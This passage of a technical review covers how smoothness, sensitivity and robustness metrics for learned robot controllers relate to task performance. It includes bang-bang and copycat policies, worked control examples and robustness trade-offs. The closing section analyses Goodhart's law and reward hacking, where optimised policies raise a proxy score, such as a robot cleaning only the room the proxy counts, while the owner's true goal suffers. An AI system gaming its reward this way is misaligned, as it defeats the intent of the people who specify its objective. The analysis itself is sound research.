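| Integrated squared jerk | 1/32 | About the same | Moving in the opposite direction |
| LDLJ | The same | About the same | Making the movement larger |
| SPARC | The same, below the cap | About the same | Turning without a change of speed |

SPARC uses only speed, which explains the last row. A hand that speeds up once and slows down once gets the same score whether it moves straight to the cup or in a circle.

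None of these measures can distinguish necessary interruptions from unnecessary ones. A person reaching through a set point on the way to a target has to slow down there, so Balasubramanian and colleagues warn against comparing smoothness between different tasks. They also show that when a long recording of repeated movements is scored as a whole, SPARC and LDLJ give a worse score to a person who moves back and forth 20 times than to one who does it 10 times, even if every movement is identical. They solve this by splitting the recording into separate movements, scoring each one, and averaging the scores.

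Kress-Gazit and colleagues scored the bowl-pushing robot only up to its first contact with the bowl, which is close to a single reach. Yang and colleagues define SPARC over a time interval, and their policies' average scores range from −6.87 to −16.52 on pick-and-place tasks that often contain several reaches. If those intervals are whole episodes, some of the difference between these averages and −1.6 comes from the number of movements in the task rather than clumsiness.

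The evidence that SPARC is a valid measure of smoothness also comes mostly from reaching movements. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier review that concluded SPARC was the only valid smoothness measure for reaching and grasping after a stroke. This doesn't establish that SPARC is equally valid for robot tasks such as folding a shirt.

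### Why people move smoothly

The idea that smoothness is a sign of quality comes from the study of human movement. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, people's movements become smoother as they grow up, practise a skill or recover from a stroke. When a healthy adult reaches for something, the hand moves in an almost straight line and its speed follows a single bell-shaped curve.

Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, proposed that the nervous system chooses the movement with the least integrated squared jerk. Flash and Hogan found that this model predicted the details of real arm movements in a plane. For a reach of distance d that starts and ends at rest, *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives the solution as

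x(t) = d (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

where τ is the fraction of the movement time that has passed.

The model fits well, but it doesn't explain why a nervous system should minimize the third derivative of position. Harris and Wolpert (1998), in *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning*, offered an explanation that doesn't assume smoothness is a goal. They assumed that the nerve signals controlling muscles are noisy and that the noise grows with the size of the signal, so a person who wants to reach a target accurately should avoid very strong commands. The movements they computed to have the least variation at the endpoint were smooth, with the same bell-shaped speed curve. Todorov later linked the trade-off between speed and accuracy to the same kind of noise.

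Researchers have not settled on one criterion. Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, proposes that people minimise changes in muscle stress. The difference between the first two theories matters to someone designing a reward. Flash and Hogan treat smoothness as the goal, while Harris and Wolpert argue that people aim for accuracy and move smoothly because that is the most accurate way to move an arm with slow muscles and noisy nerves.

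On the second theory, smoothness is a by-product of accuracy, so a smoothness penalty doesn't reward accuracy itself. A minimum-jerk reach to a point 10 centimetres left of the cup has the same jerk as an equally long reach to the cup. A robot also has different noise, and motors instead of muscles, so its most accurate movement may not be its smoothest.

### One metre from rest to rest

A simple calculation shows how much these goals can differ. A controller must move a 1-kilogram mass 1 metre, from rest to rest, with a force of at most 1 newton.

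The quickest controller applies full thrust for one second and full braking for the next. The minimum-jerk movement changes its force gradually and needs 2.40 seconds to keep that force within the limit. The third controller minimises the integral of squared force, a measure of control energy. Its force falls linearly from 1 to −1 newtons over 2.45 seconds. The last three columns assume 100 samples per second and include the moments when the force switches on and off.

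| Controller | Time (s) | Integral of squared force (N²s) | Sum of squared changes in force (N²) | LDLJ | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust, full braking | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.0 | −8.5 | −1.4 |
| Minimum jerk | 2.40 | 1.24 | 0.09 | −5.3 | −1.4 |
| Minimum energy | 2.45 | 0.82 | 2.0 | −9.0 | −1.6 |

The fastest controller has by far the roughest commands. The controller with the smoothest commands is 20 per cent slower, which matters if the job is to move the mass as soon as possible.

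The two motion measures rank the movements differently. By SPARC, the controller that switches straight from full thrust to full braking is as smooth as the minimum-jerk movement. This fits SPARC's purpose of measuring interruptions, since the speed rises once and falls once. An engineer worried about damage to gear teeth needs another measure. By LDLJ, the minimum-energy movement is the worst of the three because its force switches on and off abruptly and its peak speed is low. If the recording omits the two instants when the force switches, its score improves to −4.2, the best of the three.

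The computed jerk also depends on the time between samples, because in theory an instant change of force has infinite jerk. Raising the sampling rate to 1,000 per second lowers the LDLJ of the full-thrust controller from −8.5 to −10.8, even though the movement is the same.

The minimum-jerk movement has a lower value in the energy column than the full-thrust one because it takes longer, not because it is smoother. If all three movements take 2.45 seconds, the thrust-and-brake controller, the most abrupt of the three, needs only two-thirds of a newton. Its integral of squared force is then 1.09, slightly less than the 1.17 for minimum jerk.

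Accuracy follows the same pattern. If the force carries random noise proportional to its size, as in Harris and Wolpert's theory, the variance of the final position is proportional to the integral of F²(T − t)², because earlier errors have longer to push the mass off course. With all three movements lasting 2.45 seconds, this integral is 1.96 for minimum energy, 2.18 for thrust and brake, and 2.33 for minimum jerk, so the smoothest movement is the least accurate for this machine.

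That does not count against Harris and Wolpert's account of human movement. Muscles build up force gradually, so a sudden change of force would require a very large and noisy nerve signal. The mass in the example has no such delay. A designer who wants accuracy can put realistic noise and motor delays in the simulator and reward accuracy, and the policy will then be as smooth as accuracy requires on that robot.

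### Bang-bang policies

A bang-bang controller always applies full force in one direction or the other. Learned policies often behave almost this way. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explained why and tested how much performance a policy loses when it is restricted to full force.

Their explanation uses a standard result from optimal control. For many machines, the action a enters the equations of motion linearly. At each moment the best action then maximises

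b·a − c(a)

where c(a) is the cost of the action and b is the benefit of pushing a little harder in the current state. If actions cost nothing, this is a straight line, and a straight line between −1 and 1 is highest at one end. If the cost is |a|, the best action is full force or none, depending on whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Only a cost such as a² has its best value in between, at a = b/2.

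For the unit mass, minimizing time gives full thrust followed by full braking, while minimizing squared force gives a force that changes linearly with time. Minimizing total |F| over 2.45 seconds gives 0.52 seconds of thrust, 1.41 of coasting and 0.52 of braking.

Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual continuous range of actions in four reinforcement learning algorithms with a choice between −1 and 1 for each motor, known as bang-bang control. A running robot with six motors then has 64 possible commands. They trained these policies on standard simulated tasks, including running, walking and balancing a pole on a cart, and reported the returns mostly as learning curves. In general the bang-bang policies matched the ordinary ones, with exceptions such as one algorithm's failure to spin an object with a simulated finger. When the reward included an action penalty, bang-bang policies could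 still balance the pole, but they kept using full force and incurring the penalty when almost no force was needed.

The ordinary policies could choose any action, but on several tasks they also used mostly extreme ones. The team then trained bang-bang policies, which can take only extreme actions, to imitate fully trained ordinary policies. This worked well on every task except the simulated humanoid, so intermediate actions had contributed little on the other tasks.

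These results show that a controller can earn a high return on such tasks with very rough commands, but not that a real robot should move this way. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the simulated bodies filtered the commands, much as the heavy mass did above, and they note that bang-bang control can damage real machines. They also conclude that return alone is not enough to compare algorithms.

Policies sometimes learn extreme actions even when these are not optimal, so optimal control does not explain every case. Mysore and colleagues built a simple tracking task in which the policy sees its distance to a goal and outputs how far to move. The ideal action equals the distance, so it should be small near the goal. The policies instead learned nearly full-force actions in either direction and oscillated around the goal. The team suspected that the policies began oscillating early in training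 and then had trouble unlearning it.

Rough commands were still common in later experiments. Ahmed and colleagues trained ordinary policies and found standard deviations of action jerk of 6.8 on the half-cheetah and 8.012 on the hopper. The maximum for actions between −1 and 1 is 8, which a command would reach by flipping from one limit to the other at every step. The hopper's figure is slightly higher, perhaps because the team measured the commands before the simulator clipped them.

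### Policies that copy their last action

Imitation learning can go wrong in the opposite way. A person demonstrating a task usually repeats nearly the same command from one moment to the next. A policy that can see its previous action, or work it out from recent observations, can therefore match most of a demonstration by repeating itself:

a₍t₎ = a₍t−1₎

Wen and colleagues studied such policies in 2020 and called them copycat agents. A policy that exactly copies its previous command has a constant output, so it gets a perfect score on every measure of command smoothness.

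Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds with the throttle at 0, then drives for 30 seconds with the throttle at 0.3, while a computer records ten commands per second. A policy that copies the previous command predicts 598 of the 599 commands after the first exactly, missing only the one when the light changes. Its average squared error is 0.00015. Another policy responds to the light and drives off on time, but its throttle is always wrong by 0.02, which gives an average squared error of 0.0004. Behaviour cloning would therefore select the policy that copies.

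When the copycat policy drives on the road, the throttle starts at 0 and stays there, so the car never moves. During training, the previous action it received always came from the driver, who eventually pressed the pedal. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own output, so it keeps repeating 0 and behaves like the controller that always outputs zero.

The average error barely reflects the fault because the decision to drive off takes up only one step in the recording. An evaluator can find the fault by looking separately at the steps where the demonstrator changed the command, all of which the copycat gets wrong.

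Extra inputs can make this shortcut easier to find. Ahmed and colleagues add the last three actions to the observation, so that the policy's inputs show which next actions would incur a penalty. In reinforcement learning, a policy that uses these inputs to stand still loses any reward that depends on moving. Behaviour cloning has no such reward, and the previous action is often the best single predictor of the next one.

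## Sensitivity to disturbed observations, and robustness

Sensors are never perfectly accurate, so it matters what a policy does when its observation is slightly wrong. Policy sensitivity is how much the action changes in response to the error, and robustness is how well the robot still does its task. A policy with low sensitivity can still perform badly, as the copycat driving policy does. Dirt on the camera lens doesn't change its commands, but the car stays at the traffic light even when the lens is clean.

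### Measuring policy sensitivity

A small error δ in the observation changes the action by about Jδ, where J is the policy's Jacobian. This is a matrix of derivatives whose entry ∂aᵢ/∂oⱼ is the change in action i per unit change in input j. The half-cheetah's policy has six actions and 17 inputs, so its Jacobian has 102 entries, whose values vary with the observation.

Researchers usually reduce J to a single number, its norm. The Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that if every input carries independent random error with variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖_F². Averaging the norm over many observations gives a score for the whole policy.

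The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case instead. It is the smallest number L for which

‖π(o) − π(o′)‖ ≤ L ‖o − o′‖

holds for every pair of observations o and o′. It covers large errors as well as small ones, and it also covers observations that the robot will never meet. Computing it exactly for a neural network is hard, so researchers often use an upper bound that they calculate from the network's weights.

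These numbers can support opposite conclusions about the same controller. A bang-bang controller that applies full force forwards when its input is positive and full force backwards when it is negative has a Jacobian of zero everywhere except at the switching point, so its average Jacobian norm over a recording would probably be zero. Yet it has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a tiny error near the switching point can reverse the motor.

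A direct test avoids that problem. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a policy's observations as it ran and averaged the squared change in its action. They scaled the noise to the normal variation of each input. Without such scaling, the result depends on the units. For example, changing an angle from radians to degrees would make the policy look 57 times less sensitive to it.

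### How sensitivity affects smoothness

Sensitivity also determines how smoothly a policy acts. Suppose the policy observes o = s + ε, where s is the true state and ε the sensor noise. For a differentiable policy without memory, Ahn and colleagues write the action's rate of change as

da/dt = J (ds/dt) + J (dε/dt)

The first term is the policy's response to the robot's real movement, and the second is its response to noise. If the policy changes a joint's torque by 5 newton-metres per radian and the joint turns at 1 radian per second, the first term is 5 newton-metres per second. If the sensor takes 100 readings a second and noise shifts each reading by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) from the one before, the noise also changes at 1 radian per second, so the second term is as large as the first.

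A small Jacobian norm limits both terms, so an insensitive policy sends smooth commands as long as the state doesn't change too fast. But smooth commands in a simulator without sensor noise don't imply an insensitive policy. They only require the first term to be small, and it can be small even if the policy is very sensitive to something that never changes in the simulator. For example, a walking policy that responds strongly to a slope sensor might still act smoothly on flat simulated ground, but noise in that sensor would make its legs twitch.

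Ahn and colleagues trained policies for the hopper with a penalty on changes between consecutive actions. With accurate observations, the policies had an average smoothness score of 0.259, where lower is smoother. Adding noise of up to half of each input's standard deviation raised the score to 1.429, more than five times as high. Anyone who reports a smoothness score therefore has to say how noisy the observations were.

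### Robustness to what?

Robustness can only be measured against a specified disturbance. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested policies under four kinds of disturbance: noise in the observations, noise in the actions, physical conditions such as wind that fluctuated at every step, and changes to quantities such as body mass and friction that lasted a whole episode. The table gives average returns for a simulated two-legged walker. The last column is for policies trained with the same kind of disturbance at a strength of 0.2.

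| Disturbance | None | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 | Strength 0.4, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Action noise | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Fluctuating conditions | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| Changed dynamics | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

The strengths are not comparable between rows, so the table can't show which kind of disturbance is worst for a robot. It does show that the effect of training with a disturbance varies by kind. Training with action noise doubled the return under strong action noise, while training with changed dynamics made no difference at a strength of 0.4.

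Random noise may also miss the most damaging errors. In an adversarial test, an opponent chooses the worst false observation within a distance ε of the true one. This affects the robot's real state only through the actions the policy takes in response. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) measures a policy by its expected return under such disturbances. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines a robustness gap as the return without an opponent minus the return against the worst one.

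A small gap can simply mean that the policy had little to lose. The controller that always outputs zero ignores every false observation and has a gap of zero. A milder version of this problem appears in the hopper results of Ahn and colleagues, who used random noise:

| Training | Return, accurate observations | Return, strongest noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,658 | 1,343 | 1,315 |
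| Penalty on the Jacobian | 1,878 | 1,228 | 650 |
| Penalty on changes between actions | 3,002 | 1,743 | 1,259 |

The Jacobian penalty halved the return lost to noise, but only by lowering the return without noise. With noise, those policies did no better than ordinary ones. Ahn and colleagues also found that the two penalties produced about the same policy sensitivity on this robot, so one could not have told from sensitivity which policies performed better.

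A threshold on performance gives a more useful definition of robustness. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) looks for the largest error in the assumed sensor model that still keeps a policy's value above a set level. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) looks for the largest set of observation errors that keeps the loss of return within a chosen tolerance, and warns that an error size suited to one task or algorithm may not suit another. If the threshold is an absolute level of performance, an idle controller can't count as robust merely because its performance is already too low to fall further.

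### A system with one state

A very small system shows how sensitivity, effort and the different kinds of robustness relate. Let x be an error that the controller should keep near zero, such as the lean of a pole. If nobody acts, it grows by 20 per cent at every step:

next x = 1.2x + u

The controller observes x and applies u = −kx. Its Jacobian is −k everywhere, so its sensitivity is the gain k. Each step multiplies the error by c = 1.2 − k. The error decays only if c is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.2 and 2.2.

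From a starting error of 1, the error after t steps is cᵗ. Adding up the squares gives

summed squared error = 1 / (1 − c²)

control energy = k² / (1 − c²)

If each observation carries independent noise n with variance 1, the controller applies −k(x + n) and the next error is cx − kn. The variance V of the error settles where V = c²V + k², so V = k²/(1 − c²), the same expression as the energy. If the observations are accurate but a random push of variance 1 hits the system at every step, the error variance settles at 1/(1 − c²), the same as the summed squared error.

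| | k = 0.21 | k = 0.367 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error left after one step | 99% | 83% | 0% |
| Energy from x = 1; also error variance per unit of observation-noise variance | 2.22 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Summed squared error from x = 1; also error variance per unit of push variance | 50.3 | 3.27 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared action rate per unit of observation-noise variance | 0.11 | 0.39 | 10.5 |
| Growth factor at which control fails | 1.21 | 1.37 | 2.20 |

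The gain of 0.21 is close to the lowest that works at all. It has the least sensitivity and by far the smoothest commands under observation noise, but it is the worst of the three on energy, accuracy, and robustness to either observation noise or pushes. Each of its corrections is small, but more than a third of the original error remains after 100 steps, so the controller has to keep correcting and uses five times as much energy as with the middle gain. It is also vulnerable to sensor noise because it removes the small error from each false reading so slowly that errors from hundreds of other readings accumulate.

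Which of the other two gains is better depends on the disturbance. A gain of 0.367 uses the least energy and is best against observation noise. Against pushes, the best gain is 1.2, which removes the whole error in one step but also reacts to every false reading. If observation noise and pushes both have variance 1, the best gain is about 0.8.

The controllers rank differently again when the system itself changes. If the error grows by 25 per cent per step instead of 20, the gain of 0.21 no longer controls it, while the other two still do. If each command instead arrives one step late, only gains between 0.2 and 1 work. The two lower gains are within this range, but the gain of 1.2, which was the best against pushes, makes the error swing back and forth and grow by about 10 per cent per step.

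### Controllers that ignore their sensors

An open-loop controller sends a planned sequence of commands without using any observations, so its policy sensitivity is exactly zero. In the one-state system, such a plan could apply −1.2 at the first step and nothing afterwards. If the starting error is exactly 1, this removes the error. If the starting error is 1.01, the plan leaves an error of 0.012, which grows uncorrected to almost 3 over the next thirty steps.

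The plan fails because errors grow on their own. If they shrank by 20 per cent at each step, the machine would recover from the mistake under the same plan, or with no control at all. Whether a controller can be insensitive to its observations without failing therefore depends on whether errors grow or shrink when nothing corrects them.

Some simulated robots turn out to be more forgiving than people expected. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint towards a target angle that follows a sine wave:

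q_target = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

The amplitude a, offset b and phase shift φ can differ between joints, and the phase θ advances at one speed in the first half of each cycle and another in the second. A search program chose these numbers by running the robot and comparing returns. A low-level controller still measured the joint angles to convert targets into torques, but no observation affected the targets. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and each method was given a million training steps.

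| Simulated robot | Return, open-loop | Return, SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 240 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 3,192 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 |

The open-loop controller did best on the swimmer, which cannot fall over. On the other robots, SAC's return was 2.1 to 4.4 times as high as the open-loop controller's. Some of the open-loop returns are also less impressive than they look, because an ant could collect about 1,000 points by staying still at a permitted height.

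Raffin and colleagues then disturbed one sensor, either adding noise to it or making it fail. The open-loop controller was unaffected, but SAC's return fell quickly. Another SAC policy, trained with noise in that sensor, learned to disregard it and kept much more of its return, so the ordinary policy had become sensitive to an input it didn't need.

The open-loop controllers lost performance in only one test, which applied about 50 small pushes per episode. They cannot detect a push, recover from a fall, or turn towards a goal. In a laboratory test of forward speed on a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints, the open-loop gait reached 0.36 metres per second and the SAC policy only 0.04. The robot only had to move forwards, so the test required none of these abilities.

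### Does robustness cost performance?

Engineers have long suspected that a controller tuned for the best performance under expected conditions will be fragile under others. The standard example comes from Doyle's 1978 paper on linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. In this problem, a linear system is subject to Gaussian noise, and the controller sees only part of the state, through noisy measurements. It must minimise the average of squared errors plus squared effort. The optimal controller is known exactly. It estimates the hidden state, then applies a fixed gain to the estimate.

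Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reworked Doyle's example for a controller that acts ten times a second. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the machine responds to commands 0.07 per cent more strongly than the model assumed, or 2 per cent more weakly, and no real motor matches its model that closely. Controllers that measure the whole state don't have this problem, because their optimal gain has a guaranteed safety margin. In the one-state system, for instance, the minimum-energy gain still works if the motor loses 45 per cent of its strength.

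Reinforcement learning found nearly the same controller, and it was similarly fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points, without giving the policy the machine's equations. The best policy had a cost 8.3 per cent above the optimum and failed if the machine's response was 1.1 per cent too strong.

Training with stronger random pushes makes the margins in Doyle's example even smaller, because strong pushes make it worthwhile to react forcefully. In the one-state system, they likewise favoured the highest of the three gains, which was also the one that a delay made unstable. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the commands during training by a random factor, between 0.6 and 1.4 in the strongest version. This widened the margins but raised the cost, so a designer could choose how much performance to give up.

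The second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, suggests that robustness sometimes requires little loss of performance. In 25 training runs without the random factor, the policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. Their guaranteed tolerance to a stronger response ranged from 1.3 to 31 per cent. Policies with similar returns can therefore differ greatly in robustness, so an engineer cannot identify the more robust one from return alone.

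Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, worked out when the price is high. For a linear system whose full state is visible, they compared the best controller for random noise with one designed to withstand worst-case disturbances as well. The extra cost of the second controller under ordinary noise is at most proportional to

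σ² / (γ⁴ ν)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, γ is a design setting that is lower for more cautious controllers, and ν describes how easily the motors can move the system in the direction that is hardest to move. If the motors can push effectively in every direction, making the controller robust sacrifices little performance. Lee and colleagues also proved a lower limit on this sacrifice, which grows with how strongly disturbances can excite the system, so in some machines any robust design must give up some performance.

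Learned controllers that work from images appear to run into the same limits. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues studied a cart that balances a stick while a camera watches one point on it. Moving that point up or down the stick changes the best performance any controller could achieve. The researchers found that these limits also affected how well learned controllers performed and how much data they needed. Some fragility therefore comes from the machine and its sensors rather than the policy.

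*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. If the dynamics can change by σ, at least one policy that is optimal under normal conditions loses at most σH₀ in average reward per step, where H₀ is a constant of the problem. If the owner would accept a loss of σH₀, that policy is robust enough. This is consistent with Doyle's example, in which a change of less than a tenth of a per cent turns a finite cost into an unlimited one, so no small bound could apply to that controller. The result guarantees only that such a policy exists, and training may find a different optimum.

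### Training against false observations

Disturbed observations create a more direct conflict. Suppose a robot stands at a fork, with a cup on either the left or the right. With accurate observations, a policy that turns towards the cup always succeeds. But an opponent who can swap the two observations can make this policy fail every time. A policy that always turns the same way, whatever it observes, still succeeds whenever the cup is on that side.

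Without an opponent, reinforcement learning can rely on one policy being optimal from every state. When an opponent disturbs the observations, the designer has to decide which states matter more. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an optimal robust policy may not exist. As a compromise, they proposed training for return while penalising the difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true observation and at nearby false ones. The designer sets the weight on that penalty according to how much ordinary performance they are willing to risk.

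The trade-off in the fork example depends on an opponent strong enough to make left look like right. When the errors are smaller, a policy can often ignore them and still tell the two cases apart. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness* also describes 2020 work in which a smoothness penalty improved both ordinary performance and robustness for two algorithms, and a 2024 method that raised ordinary and robust returns together. Ahn and colleagues found that penalising changes between consecutive actions gave a higher average return than ordinary training on the hopper and the walker at every noise level they tried, including zero.

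Zhao and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern, in which policies with higher return in training tended to have lower return under disturbance. They compared seven variants of one algorithm on five simulated robots and correlated return in training with return under each of four disturbances. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative, the strongest being −0.95 for the half-cheetah with observation noise. Each correlation rests on only seven policies, so the individual values mean little, but the general direction is hard to dismiss. On the walker, both returns rose at first, but return under disturbance then fell as training continued.

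These findings can all be true because the theory and the experiments concern different policies. Theorems about a trade-off apply to the best possible policies. Ordinary training usually stops well short of those, and the policies it finds may be needlessly sensitive, like the one Raffin and colleagues found reacting to a useless sensor. Removing that sensitivity improves robustness without reducing performance. Once it is gone, making the policy more robust does reduce performance.

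In the walker experiments of Zhao and colleagues, training with observation noise barely changed the noise-free return, at 3,683 compared with 3,724. Training with changed dynamics lowered it to 3,418, and also lowered the return under mild changes of the kind used in training. This difference is a practical reason to distrust a robustness weight chosen on another task.

### Sensitivity and generalisation

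The best evidence that low sensitivity goes with good generalisation comes from image classification. Novak and colleagues trained thousands of networks on four image datasets and measured the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training images and on new ones. Networks with a lower average Jacobian norm had smaller gaps on all four datasets. Four choices that affect generalisation also changed the norm in the expected direction; for example, training on random labels raised both the norm and the gap.

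The correlation did not hold for every image. The network misclassified most of the images with the highest norms, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones. A network can therefore misclassify an image even when small changes to that image barely affect the output.

The study is hard to apply to robots for two reasons. First, Novak and colleagues mostly included only networks that classified every training image correctly, which excludes any network that ignores its input. Their result therefore only compares models that have already learned the training task, and is not evidence in favour of a controller that always outputs zero. Second, they attribute the correlation to the fact that natural images usually keep their label when a few pixels change, and they warn against assuming the same of other kinds of task. Pole balancing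 lacks this property near the upright position, where a tiny change in angle reverses the direction the cart should move.

There is much less direct evidence from control. In *Robustness and Generalization in Quantum Reinforcement Learning via Lipschitz Regularization*, Meyer, Berberich and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. Their policy was a small quantum circuit instead of a neural network, but the penalty works in the same way. They calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the circuit's parameters and penalised large values of those parameters, with a weight λ.

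They first trained 100 policies at each penalty weight and added noise to the observations. Policies trained with a weight of 0.3 had better returns than those without a penalty at every noise level, and still balanced the pole almost perfectly without noise. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 prevented training from reaching full performance. They then started the pole at angles and speeds outside the training range. In this test, 0.1 and 0.2 were the better weights, and policies with a weight of 0.4 mostly did worse than those without a penalty.

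In another experiment, training widened the range of starting speeds in four steps, moving to the next step once a policy had mastered the current range. Each run ended after 1,000 failures. The table gives the share of runs that mastered the two widest ranges.

| Weight on the penalty | Speeds up to 1.25 | Speeds up to 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 8% |

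On the widest range, a small penalty on sensitivity helped greatly, but doubling it removed nearly all of the benefit. Runs without a penalty had used an average of 991 of the 1,000 permitted failures, and some might have succeeded with more attempts. The penalty may therefore have made learning faster without making the final policies more general. The best weight was 0.3 for sensor noise and 0.1 here, so a designer couldn't have tuned the policy on noise and assumed that it would generalise.

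Certified adversarial training aims to guarantee a policy's behaviour within a set distance of the true observation, but it has limited how well policies generalise, according to *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The paper describes this as evidence for rethinking the definition of robustness, as Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) had called for. The result fits an earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues, whose adversarial training sometimes improved performance under disturbances but often made it worse.

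The newer methods that raise both ordinary and adversarial returns answer part of this criticism, since they show that a policy can resist an opponent without losing return. They don't show whether policies also cope better with changes that the opponent never made. A policy that has learned to ignore errors of up to 0.1 in every sensor can still fall over on a floor with half the friction, where its sensors are accurate but it has to respond to their readings differently.

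## How a measure of quality comes apart from the task when it is optimised

Controllers that do their job well often use little energy, move smoothly and react little to sensor noise. This does not imply that a policy with a better score on one of these measures is probably a better controller, or that training for the score will improve the controller.

### From a good score to a good controller

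Most smooth controllers may be bad even if most good ones are smooth, because it is easier to be smooth by barely moving than by completing the task. Suppose a laboratory has 100 policies from various stages of training. Twenty complete the task, and 16 of those are smooth. Of the 80 that fail, 70 are smooth because they barely move, and the other 10 are rough because they flail. Then 16 of the 86 smooth policies succeed (19 per cent), compared with 4 of the 14 rough ones (29 per cent). If the laboratory first discards the 70 that barely move, all 16 remaining smooth policies succeed, compared with the same 4 of the 14 rough ones. Discarding those 70 policies is enough to change the correlation between smoothness and success from negative to positive.

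Even if smoothness correlates positively with task performance among the policies that matter, training for smoothness helps only if the changes that make a policy smoother also make it better at the task. Harris and Wolpert argue that people move smoothly because they are trying to be accurate. A policy in training could become smoother by becoming more accurate, but it could also become smoother by moving less.

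Training also produces policies with scores far outside the range in which anyone measured the correlation, and the relationship may be different there.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection to the goal.

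In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a smoothness rating is the sum of a policy's skill and an unrelated quantity, such as how slowly it moves, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A policy rated 2 points above average then has, on average, only 1 point of extra skill, so choosing the smoothest policy still improves expected skill, but only by half the difference in ratings.

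The result can be worse if the part of the proxy unrelated to the goal sometimes takes extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if this part has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. A ranking by smoothness could show this effect if a few policies earn extreme scores by hardly moving.

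The extremal variant concerns relationships that change outside the observed range. In the one-state system of the previous section, the gain k is the policy's sensitivity. With observation noise and pushes both of variance 1, lowering k from 1.2 to 0.8 reduces the error variance from 2.44 to 1.95. A straight line through those two points predicts 1.46 at k = 0.4, but the true value is 3.22. A designer who relies on the line has oversimplified a relationship that holds at all three gains. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, in which a different relationship takes over, as happens at k = 0.2, where the controller stops working.

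In the causal variant, an intervention changes how the proxy relates to the goal. For example, an engineer can improve a robot's smoothness score by filtering the recorded commands before scoring them, without changing how the robot moves. In a subtler case, one cause produces both the proxy and the goal. If training makes policies both smoother and more successful, smoothness predicts success among policies with different amounts of training. Once the laboratory has trained every policy to the same standard, the remaining differences in smoothness have other causes and may not predict success.

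The adversarial variant involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly invented, of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if buyers compared robot policies by Mysore's smoothness score, a company could improve its score without changing its policy by recording for longer, because the score can depend on the length of the recording.

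### When a proxy cannot mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy and the owner's true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the order of two cleaning plans, although it sometimes gives unequal plans the same score.

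This safety disappears when policies can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing then scores higher on the proxy than a robot that cleans the kitchen every day. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When all policies that may act at random are allowed, an unhackable proxy must rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

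The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F is how often the policy π does so, with later visits counting less. Two reward functions put different weights on the same frequencies. Unless they rank all policies alike, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes of this kind are still available.

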